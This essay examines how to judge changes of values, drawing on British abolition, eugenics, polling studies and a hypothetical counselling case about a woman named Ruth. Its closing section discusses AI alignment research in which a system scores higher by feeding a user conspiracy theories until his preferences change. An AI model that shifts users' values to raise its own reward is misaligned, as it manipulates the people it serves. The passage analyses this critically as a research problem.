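Three claims about a change of values can each be true without the others: that persuasion caused it, that people would endorse it on informed reflection, and that it was an improvement. A conqueror who forces a country to free its slaves improves it without persuading anybody. A speech full of lies may persuade its audience to accept a change they would have rejected had they known the facts. Historians can directly investigate whether persuasion caused a change, using letters, petitions, votes and comparisons between countries. The historical record bears only indirectly on whether people would have endorsed the change on reflection,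 because that reflection never took place. Judging whether the change was an improvement requires a standard of improvement, which historical evidence can't supply.

The first claim belongs to what *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) calls a descriptive account of value change, and the third to a normative account. Van de Poel's example is the loosening of sexual morals in the Netherlands after the contraceptive pill arrived in the early 1960s. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives that often failed, because failures led to abortions, and the pill removed that worry. Women could also take it for medical reasons, so using it revealed little about their sex lives. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were on the pill. Someone can accept this explanation and still welcome the new morals, deplore them or not care. Van de Poel concludes that the two kinds of account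 are "relatively independent". People's reasons for changing may affect how we judge the change, but they do not determine our judgment.

He also draws on work by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that should make historians cautious about inferring values from behaviour. Everyone in a group may follow a norm that they all privately reject, because each thinks the others support it and would punish anyone who broke it. In several countries, for example, surveys have found that female genital cutting is much more common than approval of it. If people abandoned such a practice once they learned what their neighbours thought, the change would look like a moral revolution even though nobody's values had changed.

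### Why Britain gave up slavery

In 1787 campaigners, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, their chief investigator, interviewed sailors and collected records of deaths at sea. The committee circulated a diagram of a slave ship, the *Brookes*, with captives packed in rows below deck. By 1792 the public had sent Parliament 519 petitions against the trade. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords let the matter drop. War with France and a slave revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then made reform look dangerous, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. The 1833 act abolishing slavery followed another wave of petitions and a large slave rebellion in Jamaica. Under the act, slave owners were paid £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

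The historian Eric Williams explained these events economically in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the West Indian colonies lost much of their importance to Britain once the American colonies broke away. West Indian planters produced more sugar than the home market could take, at a higher cost than their rivals. British manufacturers wanted free trade and resented the protection that kept West Indian sugar profitable. On this account, Britain turned against slavery when it no longer suited the most powerful economic interests. Williams did not deny that the campaigners helped, but he thought other historians had greatly exaggerated their importance. He also pointed out that Britain went on buying cotton and sugar grown by slaves in other countries.

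If Williams was right, argument and information played only a minor part in the change. It could still have been an improvement, since people freed because their labour is no longer profitable are as free as people freed through argument.

Seymour Drescher attacked the economic premise in *Econocide* (1977). Using trade figures, he argued that the slave economy of the British West Indies was still growing, not declining, when Parliament cut off its supply of labour by banning the slave trade. The islands had a larger share of British trade in the early 1800s than before the American war. The revolution in Saint-Domingue had removed their main competitor, and Britain had just acquired new land suitable for sugar. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) later estimated that the campaign to suppress the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

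The economic explanation still has support. David Ryden, in *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition, 1783–1807* (2009), argues that a glut of sugar had pushed many planters into serious difficulty just before the vote of 1807. That may help explain why abolition passed that year and not earlier, but not why hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions in 1792, when sugar prices were high and most signers had nothing to gain.

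Ruling out economic self-interest does not show that argument persuaded people. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), shows that many people in Britain disapproved of slavery decades before the abolition campaign but did nothing about it. He argues that they began to act in the 1780s largely because of the American war. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy for talking about liberty while profiting from slaves, and defeat made the British anxious about the moral standing of their empire. Independence also separated West Indian planters from mainland American slaveholders, who would have been powerful allies in Parliament's disputes over slavery.

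Many campaigners had other aims too. Evangelicals such as William Wilberforce hoped to make the whole nation more religious. Leading a popular moral cause gave them prestige, the "moral capital" of Brown's title, which they could use for that purpose. Brown does not think they were insincere. But on his account, the main arguments had long been available, and people were now hearing them in a new situation. For many people, the change in values was probably a change of priority, in that they had always thought slavery regrettable but now cared enough to give up sugar.

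The case of John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", is a problem for the view that vivid information is enough to change someone's values. Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s, after his religious conversion, and later recalled that he had felt no scruples about whether the trade was lawful. He had seen what the petitioners only read about, yet he did not publish his attack on the trade until 1788, more than thirty years after he left the sea, when the campaign had already made it a public question. A follower of Brandt could reply that Newton had never properly attended to what he knew. That may be true, but if so, it took other people's campaigning to make him do so.

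Planters also knew far more about slavery than the average petitioner in Manchester. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson explains why their knowledge did so little good. She argues that power biases moral reasoning, because people who can do as they like to others find it easy to believe that they are entitled to. In her view, more argument among the powerful will not correct this bias. She thinks it was corrected through contention, in which people excluded by the existing arrangements, and their allies, made demands that the powerful could not ignore. Contention included petitions, boycotts, and the autobiography that Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published in 1789. It also included slave rebellions, which made it harder to believe the planters' assurances that their slaves were content.

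Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment. Planters had predicted that freed slaves would not work without the whip. Where land was available, many left the plantations and farmed for themselves. This hurt the planters, but it was not evidence of idleness.

This is a plausible account of how people learned that they had been wrong, but rebellions also make slavery expensive and frightening to maintain. A member of Parliament who voted for emancipation in 1833 may have come to respect the Jamaican rebels or may only have feared another revolt. Historians can rarely separate these motives, and Anderson's claim that contention corrects bias depends on such respect having been common.

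William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning it might well not have happened. He relies heavily on Brown. Slavery had existed in a great many societies, but sustained campaigns against the institution itself had been very rare. Prosperity and education did not reliably produce such campaigns either. Drescher points out that the Dutch were literate, Protestant and commercial, yet had only a feeble antislavery movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

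Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, Denmark announced an end to its slave trade in 1792, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue won their own freedom, so abolition did not depend entirely on a committee in London. But these places were all part of the Atlantic world and shared news and pamphlets, so they are not independent trials of what societies do when they think about slavery.

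The more contingent abolition was, the less we can learn about reflection from its success. If a different outcome to the American war could have kept slavery going for another century or two, we can't infer from abolition that thinking about slavery leads people to reject it. But contingency does not refute the second claim either. Perhaps people would nearly always reject slavery under good conditions, and those conditions have been rare.

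### Trends across many societies

Some philosophers have looked for a pattern across many changes of values. The second half of *Moral Realism* (1986) extends Railton's account of Lonnie, whose wants came to fit his interests, to whole societies. Railton calls an arrangement socially rational to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they were fully and vividly informed and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that discounts some group's interests risks unrest, even if everyone in it believes it is just. Morale may fall and authority may weaken well before anyone decides that the arrangements are unfair. When the group can organise, it presses for its interests to count for more, and the society's norms shift.

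Railton cautiously suggests three historical patterns that fit this theory. Moral concern has widened from the tribe to larger groups and eventually to the species. Moral thinkers have increasingly connected right and wrong with effects on human beings, and less with divine commands or codes of honour. Norms have settled earliest where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm everyone else, as with theft, assault and promise-breaking. Norms about slavery, caste and the position of women have been slower to settle because one side had most of the power.

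He does not claim that history always moves this way, and notes that New World plantation slavery appeared late and lasted for hundreds of years. He also says that his theory does not endorse norms just because such a trend produced them. He calls his sketches of history "one-sided" and "simple-minded", and they are too broad to test his theory against close rivals.

The theory only partly explains the British case. Its mechanism accounts for the pressure from the slaves, but the petitioners were not defending their own interests, and Railton says little about how people come to identify with others. Pressure also makes a society take account of groups in proportion to their power, rather than counting their interests equally. At emancipation, Parliament compensated the owners but not the slaves, because only the owners had votes and friends there. Children, as Railton acknowledges, cannot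 exert such pressure.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) draws a much bolder conclusion from history. He believes that there are objective moral facts and that people can discover some of them by reason, much as they discover mathematical facts. His evidence is a long movement towards liberalism, by which he means belief in the moral equality of people, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Murder rates in Europe have fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, torture is no longer a normal part of criminal investigation, women have gained the vote, and democracy has spread to about half the world's countries.

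Huemer argues that rival explanations fail. Genes cannot have changed fast enough, since American racial segregation was respectable until the 1960s. Saying that culture changed only restates what needs explaining. If the causes were economic, it would be a coincidence that slavery, torture and the exclusion of women all declined in the same few centuries. His own explanation is that some people in every generation have slightly better moral judgment than their contemporaries. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists. Reformers tend to win, he argues, because they reason better than their opponents and, being clever, often hold influential positions.

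His critics deny that the trends are separate facts that need one deep explanation. Slavery and racism were closely connected, and the movements against them supplied ideas and tactics to campaigners for women's rights. Countries also influenced each other, through pressure as well as argument. Britain used treaties and its navy to push other countries out of the slave trade. Every country has now banned slavery, but this is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached that decision alone.

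Other critics offer different causes. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* argues that growing wealth predicts the observed changes in values better than a slow discovery of moral truth does, and that we have seen "change, not convergence." Huemer had considered a version of this argument and replied that rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal. But the post's claim is about rich societies, which can differ from poor societies in ways that rich people do not differ from poor people within a society. For instance, people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even when rich and poor families within a society have about the same number. The book *Moral Teleology* accepts that there has been moral progress, but attributes its modern forms to cultural evolution and denies that objective moral facts explain it.

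Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, points out that even real convergence supports Huemer's conclusion only if people came to agree for the right reasons. They would have to meet a sound argument, recognise that it was sound and change their minds because of it. But people also agree because a speaker is eloquent or good-looking, or because they are afraid to stand out. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room judged how far a point of light was moving. The light never moved, but their answers, which differed at first, drew together once they gave them in front of each other. A conquered people may also lose the schools and institutions that sustained its outlook, leaving its grandchildren with few arguments against the new one. Hassan concludes that Huemer's argument needs a proper history of how each change happened. Historians attribute British abolition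 to a mixture of moral conviction, war, prestige, rebellion and commercial advantage.

### When people agree about the facts

Disagreements about values often rest on different beliefs about the facts. If all of them did, sharing the facts would end these disagreements, and good reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Richard Brandt, who much later devised a test of rational desire, looked for a counterexample among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. He reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. Brandt thought this was wrong, as did most of the people he knew.

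He then looked for a difference in belief that would explain the difference in attitude. For example, the Hopi might have thought that birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and tentatively concluded that he and the Hopi disagreed about how much an animal's suffering matters, not about any fact.

Michele Moody-Adams objects in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that an outsider can never be sure of having found every relevant belief. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that two cultures agree. Another weakness is that Brandt compared what people believed, but not how vividly they pictured it. The Hopi might have changed their minds if they had dwelt on what the birds went through, but so might the many Americans of the time who hunted for sport. The study is reasonable evidence that some disagreements survive ordinary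 knowledge of the facts, but it can't show that they would survive the kind of reflection Brandt later recommended.

*The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2019) uses 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. The researchers measured how strongly people connected each position with different kinds of argument. Arguments about harm or fairness matter to both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority or purity matter mainly to conservatives. The researchers predicted that positions with better arguments from harm and fairness would gain ground in both groups, and would gain it faster the greater their advantage. The polls closely matched these predictions.

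This is some of the best evidence that arguments affect large changes in moral opinion. The forum post *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* suggests, by contrast, that gay people gained acceptance because the pill set off a sexual revolution in the 1960s. But around 1990 about three-quarters of Americans still told pollsters that sex between people of the same sex was always wrong, and the large shift in opinion came later. The pill may have helped make that shift possible, but it is a poor explanation for a change that began thirty years afterward.

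However, the people who linked arguments to positions in the polling study did so recently, after opinion had already moved, and a position may acquire good arguments partly because it has become popular. Under the proposed mechanism, arguments about harm spread further because more people are willing to listen to them, which can happen whether or not the arguments are sound. Someone who thinks that purity matters can accept all of the study's data and conclude that Americans no longer respond to an important kind of reason.

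A shift in public opinion does not mean that individuals changed their minds. Suppose 70% of older people and 30% of younger people oppose something. As the older generation dies, overall opposition will fall towards 30%, even if nobody reconsiders. To estimate how often people do reconsider, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions that an American survey had put to the same people three times over four years. If people update their views, a change between the first and second interviews should still be there at the third. If they have settled dispositions, their answers should change only temporarily. Most of the questions fitted the second pattern better. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among young people and on prominent public issues.

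Later and longer studies qualify this picture. Philipp Lersch's *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023) combined long-running surveys from five countries and found that adults do change in lasting ways, though usually only a little. Attitudes to same-sex marriage seem to be an exception to this general stability. Dawn Baunach (2012) found that most of the shift in American attitudes between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger generations replacing older ones.

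Whether individuals changed their minds or a new generation replaced them matters for reflective endorsement. If a woman who opposed same-sex marriage in 1988 supported it in 2010, we can ask her what she thinks of having changed. If she died still opposed and her granddaughter supports it, nobody went through the change, so we have no one to ask. The grandmother might have come to support it on reflection, or she might have regretted how her family had changed. The surveys can't show which, because they only show that her views are no longer counted.

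### Educated support for eugenics

Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, attracted many of the best-informed people of the early twentieth century. Several hundred American universities and colleges taught it in the 1920s. The economist John Maynard Keynes was a director of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman it had labelled "feeble-minded". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Much of the opposition came from the Catholic Church, which many progressives considered an enemy of science.

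Most educated people today find this appalling. It is also a problem for Huemer's account, because the eugenicists fit his description of reformers. They were intelligent, influential and ahead of public opinion, and they saw themselves as replacing prejudice with reason.

A defender of informed reflection can reply that the eugenicists were badly misinformed. They often were, and investigators have since found no good evidence that Carrie Buck had any mental disability. But correcting a central error did not have the effect one might expect. Suppose, as many geneticists then did, that a single recessive gene causes feeble-mindedness, so that only people with two copies are affected. If a proportion *q* of the copies in the population are of this kind, and people mate at random, the proportion affected is *q*². Preventing all affected people from having children changes *q* in the next generation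 to

*q*′ = *q* / (1 + *q*).

If everyone affected by a recessive condition is sterilised, the frequency of the gene falls from *q* to *q* / (1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. If 1% of people are affected at the start, *q* is 0.1, and reducing the share of people affected to 0.1% takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. It takes this long because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, whom nobody proposed to sterilise.

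The geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917, and they seemed to defeat the case for the programme. In 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher used the same mathematics to defend it. The proportion affected would fall from 1% to about 0.83% in the first generation alone, a 17% reduction that Fisher thought well worth having. Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer argue in *The Hidden Science of Eugenics* (1995) that most geneticists of the period understood the point about carriers but few gave up eugenics because of it. Punnett and Fisher agreed about how much sterilisation would reduce the proportion affected, but disagreed about whether the reduction was large enough to matter. Neither calculation included the effects on the people sterilised.

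Under Brandt's original standard, which used the science of the day, a eugenicist's desire for compulsory sterilisation could have been fully rational in 1925. He might have lost that desire if he had known all the facts we now have. But some supporters cared so little about the freedom of people they considered inferior that a better understanding of genetics might only have made them choose more carefully whom to sterilise.

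### Judging with the values that won

Self-ratification can occur across a whole society. Our confidence that abolition was an improvement and eugenics a disaster comes from values we hold partly because abolition succeeded and eugenics fell into disgrace. If the planters had won, their descendants might now teach children that the abolitionists were dangerous fanatics who nearly ruined the empire.

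Judging the past by present values can make even aimless change look like progress. Suppose a society's values drift at random, taking a step in each generation that is unrelated to the steps before. If the average squared length of a step is *s*², the expected squared distance between today's values and those of *n* generations ago is *ns*². Distant ancestors will therefore tend to look most wrong, grandparents less so, and parents nearly right. Any generation that looks back will tend to see values gradually approaching its own. Huemer could fairly reply that random drift would not keep the same direction for centuries in many countries at once. But a consistent direction shows only that the change has a systematic cause, which could be growing wealth just as well as growing wisdom.

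A second difficulty is that researchers who want to learn from history which kinds of reflection work must first decide which changes of values were good. They might collect examples of moral improvement and look for what they have in common. If they choose abolition, religious toleration and votes for women, they may conclude that educated reformers are good guides. Educated reformers also promoted eugenics, which would weaken that conclusion if counted as a mistake but support it if counted as an improvement. A devout traditionalist would classify the changes differently and draw different conclusions from the same historical record.

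To avoid this problem, Anderson proposes checking the process for bias without first judging the outcome. We don't need to know whether slavery is wrong to notice that colonial courts commonly refused to hear slaves' evidence against white people, or that from 1836 to 1844 the American House of Representatives automatically set aside petitions against slavery. An inquiry that silences the people with the most direct knowledge of its subject is a bad one, whatever it concludes. If people change their minds after such barriers are removed, we have some reason to trust the new opinion over the old.

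The method works well for eugenics, where it is easy to rely on hindsight. Paul Lombardo's research on the Buck case found that the lawyer who was supposed to represent Carrie Buck had close ties to the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and called no witnesses on her behalf. The people with most at stake also had almost no part in the wider debate. A careful observer in 1927 could have found all this out and distrusted the experts' consensus without knowing how later generations would judge it.

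Contention is not always a good corrective, though. White workers in California in the 1870s had real grievances against powerful employers, organised to press them, and helped to bring about the 1882 law that barred Chinese labourers from the country. Anderson can rightly answer that the Chinese workers had little say, but this shows that using contention as a check requires some view about who is entitled to be heard. That view is uncontroversial when the excluded people can speak for themselves, but the birds in Brandt's study could not. Whether ignoring them was bias depends on whether their suffering matters, which is what Brandt and the Hopi disagreed about.

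So checking the process behind a change of values requires some norms, but not a verdict on the change itself. These are mostly norms of inquiry, such as hearing those affected and not letting people judge their own case. Many people who disagreed about slavery would have accepted these norms in a dispute over land or debt, which makes them a much better starting point than a list of approved outcomes.

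### Discrediting a value by its origin

Historical explanations often seem to discredit the values they explain. When people learn that planters profited from believing Africans were inferior, they trust the planters' belief less. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain how such debunking arguments work with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you discover that your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

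An argument against a value based on its origin needs two premises. The first is that natural selection, upbringing or self-interest produced the value. The second is that this process does not tend to make people value what is worth valuing. Historians and scientists can establish the first, but the second depends on what is worth valuing, or at least on what would count as evidence of it.

Some philosophers have tried to discredit the desire to see wrongdoers suffer on the grounds that it evolved. Suppose it evolved because groups whose members punished cheats had less cheating. If punishment is right when it deters cheating, then natural selection was a fairly good guide to when punishment is right. If punishment is right only when someone deserves it, selection was probably a poor guide, since it would have favoured effective punishment whether or not anyone deserved it. So whether this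 history discredits the desire depends on one's view of what makes punishment right.

Railton's stated premise is that we have grounds for doubting a moral intuition, however firmly we hold it, if pressures to count everyone's interests played no significant role in its history. This is a reasonable test for those who agree that everyone's interests should count equally. But a believer in caste could use the same history to doubt that they should, because the idea spread through agitation by people who, in the believer's view, ought to have accepted their lower rank. Bernard Williams's test is whether people would still accept a belief after learning how those in power had taught it to them. It likewise depends on a premise, that the powerful should not be able to manufacture their own support.

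It also matters whether reflection tracks what is valuable or determines it. Dale and Saad note that nobody could discredit a rule of etiquette by showing that people's attitudes produced it, because etiquette has no other source. If what is valuable for someone likewise depends on what she would endorse, learning that her upbringing gave her a value doesn't show that she has missed anything. She might still disown the value on learning its history, as Elsa might, but she would be choosing what to endorse, not correcting a mistake about an independent fact.

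Without the second premise, arguments from origins discredit too many convictions. Brown's research suggests that some abolitionists took up their cause partly because it would bring them influence, and planters defended slavery partly because it made them rich. Nearly everyone thinks that the planters' profits cast doubt on their defence of slavery, but hardly anyone doubts that slavery was wrong because of the abolitionists' ambitions. A good reason for treating the two cases differently is that the planters were judging their own case and kept enslaved people from testifying. That reason relies on a norm about fair judgement, which the history of slavery can illustrate but could not have proved.

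## How to assess a particular change of values

Ruth's parents taught her that a wife should obey her husband, and she believed it for the first ten years of her marriage. Then she took a job at a pharmacy, read some books that a colleague lent her, and joined a women's discussion group. Two years later, she thinks obedience has no place in a good marriage and that couples should make important decisions together. She left the group a year ago when her shifts changed. Her husband thinks the group talked her into her new view, her colleague thinks she is reasoning for herself for the first time, and Ruth wonders which of them is right.

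Suppose Ruth, like many people, is uncertain about a change in her values and asks a counsellor for help. The counsellor can ask what changed and how, whether Ruth would approve of the change under certain conditions, why those conditions are the right ones, and what authority her approval would have.

### What changed, and why

Ruth may only have changed her mind about means. If she used to favour obedience because she thought it kept families happy, and then met happy couples who shared decisions, she still wants families to be happy. Her old letters are better evidence of why she favoured obedience than her memory is. If she once wrote to her sister that their aunt should go on obeying her husband even though it was making the whole family miserable, she valued obedience for its own sake at the time, and her values have since changed.

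The counsellor should also check that the new view is settled. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, the 404 people they analysed changed their answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients as they went on, while others seemed to waver at random. So it would be sensible to ask Ruth on several days whether, for example, a wife should give up her job if her husband tells her to.

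Finding out why Ruth changed is harder. One explanation is that she responded to reasons. On this account, the content of the books and discussions persuaded her, and weaker arguments would not have. Another is that she yielded to group pressure and would have adopted whatever view won the other women's approval. Suppose the counsellor first thinks these equally likely, then learns that Ruth kept her view after leaving the group and can state the case for obedience so fairly that her own mother accepts the summary. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

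| Sign | Probability if Ruth responded to reasons | Probability if Ruth yielded to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Her view persists after she leaves the group | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| She can state the opposing case fairly | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the two signs are independent given each explanation, the counsellor can multiply the starting odds by the ratio for each sign:

1 × (0.8 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.4) ≈ 4.7

The odds are now about 4.7 to 1 that Ruth responded to reasons, which is a probability of about 82%.

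This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The signs would not be independent if the group had trained its members to answer opponents, because that training could make a woman both better at stating the opposing case and more likely to keep her view. If the second sign added nothing to the first, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

Another possible explanation is that Ruth's wages had the most influence. Once she could support herself, she no longer had to obey to be secure, and she may have come to value obedience less as a result. This would be an adaptive preference in reverse, with her wants adjusting to a wider set of options. Suppose the counsellor gives all three explanations the same starting probability. If wages were the cause, the chance of Ruth's view persisting might be 0.8, since she still has the job, and the chance of her stating the opposing case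 fairly might be 0.4. The probability that she responded to reasons then falls from 82% to 56%. Checking the dates might help, since wages are a less likely cause if she changed her mind a year after she started earning but a month after she started reading.

Even a probability of 99% would only support a claim about what caused the change. To conclude that the change is endorsable, the counsellor needs a further premise, such as that people may endorse any change they made in response to reasons. Naomi's parents, for example, taught her that husbands and wives are equals. She joined a religious discussion group and came to believe that wives should obey. She has since left the group, still holds the view, and can state the case for equality fairly. Using the same numbers for Naomi again gives 82%, and with the premise about reasons, her change is as endorsable as Ruth's. Someone who accepts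 Ruth's change and rejects Naomi's is relying on a view about marriage, or about which arguments are good, that is not in the calculation.

### Whether she would approve, and under what conditions

The counsellor can test whether Ruth still approves of her change after encountering evidence and arguments that might alter her view. Ruth could spend a month reading the best defences of traditional marriage. She could also talk to contented wives who obey their husbands and to women who have left such marriages, and find out how the group chose its readings. If Ruth still approves, the counsellor knows what she thinks under these conditions. The counsellor knows much less about what Ruth would think if she fully understood what forty years of each kind of marriage would be like, because Ruth can live through only one of them.

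Ruth's husband may object that these conditions favour her new view, since she would spend the month at her job among people who share it. He would rather she spent it with the families she grew up with. Her colleague may reply that Ruth cannot think freely near people who will be angry if she reaches the wrong conclusion. Research could show that fear and tiredness make people overlook relevant facts, which would be a good reason to let Ruth rest and answer in private. But it could not show whether her childhood community would be pressuring her or guiding her, since that depends partly on whether deferring to one's elders is a good way to form values. The best the counsellor can do is look for conditions that both sides would accept in some other dispute, such as a quarrel over a will.

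How much weight Ruth's approval carries depends on what she and her husband want to use it for. Her husband wants to know whether he may keep pressing her to obey. If she formed her approval freely, that is a strong reason for him to stop, even if he still thinks she is mistaken. Ruth wants to know whether she is right about marriage. Her approval answers that question if it constitutes value, but is only evidence if it tracks value. The counsellor couldn't settle which it does by learning more about Ruth.

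### Where the four views part

If everything about the case is favourable, the four views agree. Ruth's new view survives exposure to the facts, so it passes an empirical test such as Brandt's. She reflected under conditions that most people could defend, so the change also meets the standard of those who think the test rests on a normative judgement. Suppose she has also always believed, as her parents taught her, that each person must answer for her own actions. That belief is hard to reconcile with doing whatever a husband orders, so her own standpoint supports the change. She joined and left the group freely and could have changed her mind at any point, so the change passes a process test.

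If the details were different, the views would lead to different verdicts. If the group had shunned anyone who expressed doubts, but Ruth's view survived every later test, Brandt would have to call her new desire rational, while a defender of the process test could still object to how she got it. Or suppose a fully informed adviser of the kind Railton describes would want Ruth to go back to obeying, because she would find years of quarrelling unbearable. Railton would then say that obedience is better for her. Korsgaard could reply that an arrangement that gives Ruth's judgement no weight fails to respect her humanity, even if it is peaceful.

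The standpoint view becomes harder to apply if nothing in Ruth's upbringing counted against obedience and she changed only because people trusted her at work. On Street's theory, she had no reason to give up obedience before she changed, though she now has good reason not to return to it. People who think the test rests on a normative judgement could take either side in any of these disputes, depending on which conditions of reflection they defend.

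A process test also applies to the value Ruth gave up. If her parents punished her for questioning obedience, her old view may have come from a worse process than her new one. That would be a reason to give her old view less weight, but it would not show that the new one is right.

### Two sets of values, two verdicts

Ruth can try to compare the two kinds of marriage directly. The table gives each a score out of ten, first by the values she grew up with and then by the values she holds now. These numbers are also illustrative.

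| Option | By her old values | By her new values |
|---|---|---|
| Obey her husband | 8 | 2 |
| Share decisions | 3 | 9 |

She should obey according to her old values, but share decisions according to her new ones. She may have made no mistake in either assessment, and the facts about the two marriages are the same in both.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people in this position take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. A past or future self gets more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. If Ruth's old values have weight *w* and her new ones have weight 1 − *w*, obeying scores 2 + 6*w* and sharing decisions scores 9 − 6*w*. Obeying scores higher only if *w* is more than 7/12, or about 58%, which seems unlikely now that Ruth has rejected so much of what her old self believed.

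This calculation assumes that a point on the old scale is worth the same as a point on the new one, which is difficult to establish even for one person. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks people should maximise expected utility by their present values, which would mean setting *w* to zero. That rule favours Ruth's current values today, but if she had followed it three years ago and foreseen what the group would do to her, she would have stayed away.

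Other formal models describe how preferences change, not how to choose between old and new ones. In the logic of preference change that Sven Ove Hansson developed in the 1990s, a person who changes one preference adjusts the others as little as possible to keep them consistent. If Ruth stops ranking obedience above shared decisions, she may also have to revise her view about asking permission to see a friend, but not her views about charity. The model takes the first change as given, so it cannot show whether she should have made it.

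Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to explain the first change. In their theory, people have a stable ranking of sets of properties, and their preferences change when different properties start to matter to them. Ruth may once have compared marriages only by how peaceful they were. If the discussion group got her to care about fairness too, her preferences could change without her learning any new facts. This is a plausible account of how discussion often works, but it doesn't cover changes in the ranking itself or settle whether fairness *ought* to matter to her.

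### When an adviser can change the person advised

The problem is worse if whoever is helping Ruth can also influence what she values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. They add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

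In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system scores each step by the values Bob has at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps scores −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, for a total of 100*n* − 200. Leaving him alone scores 10*n*, so converting him scores higher when there are three or more steps.

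Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is on the couch when an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she has energy, she favours being nudged even at times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. If it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no rule that uses only the numbers and the possible transitions can get both cases right. Ruth and Naomi are a similar pair, since the evidence about how each of them changed was the same.

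Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that a better model would include more about how each change came about. They answer that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice. Even someone who managed it would still have to decide which differences between Bob and Diana mattered.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system might have, and find that each leads either to undesirable influence or to excessive caution. Serving a person's initial values can lock those values in. For example, a system that had learned Ruth's wishes when she married might still be steering her back to obedience. Serving her final values lets the system change her in any way, provided she ends up pleased. If it serves the values she would have developed without it, it cannot help her improve on them. Serving an ideal set of values requires somebody to choose the ideal.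 Carroll and colleagues use very simple examples, but they assume exact knowledge of what each version of Bob and Diana wants, so the difficulty does not come from missing data.

Later work has mostly confirmed that we lack a standard for judging the changes. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), serving people's informed preferences is only a partial solution. When someone's values change, and she has not merely learned or worked something out, her new preferences are no more informed or rational than her old ones. This seems right about any part of Ruth's change that learning doesn't explain, but we can't assume it about the whole change if she learned a lot while reaching her new view. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about whole societies, and treats rewards for acting against users' true preferences as a failure of alignment.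 But Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single set of true preferences that a system could serve.

In response to Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran argue that robustness makes alignment trivial without a further standard for evaluating changes in preferences. They suggest that a person's changing values should stay coherent, reflectively endorsed, well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. These requirements are reasonable but can conflict. If Ruth's group shunned doubters and she now endorses her change on reflection, a designer would have to decide which requirement takes priority.

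### Acting while the standard is in dispute

Ruth cannot wait for philosophers to agree, because she has only a month to answer the pharmacy's offer of a promotion. Her husband has told her to refuse it.

Ruth could choose to act on her new values only if several different tests support them. If her new view holds up once she knows the facts, fits values she has always held and came about without coercion, she need not know which test is correct. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict rule of this kind for AI systems, under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. But such a rule may permit only inaction, as it does for both Bob and Diana. For Ruth, inaction would presumably mean continuing to obey, so the rule would protect a value mainly because her parents taught it to her first. She can reduce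 this bias by requiring her old value to pass the same tests. Somebody still has to choose the tests, though, and her husband may want to include the approval of their elders.

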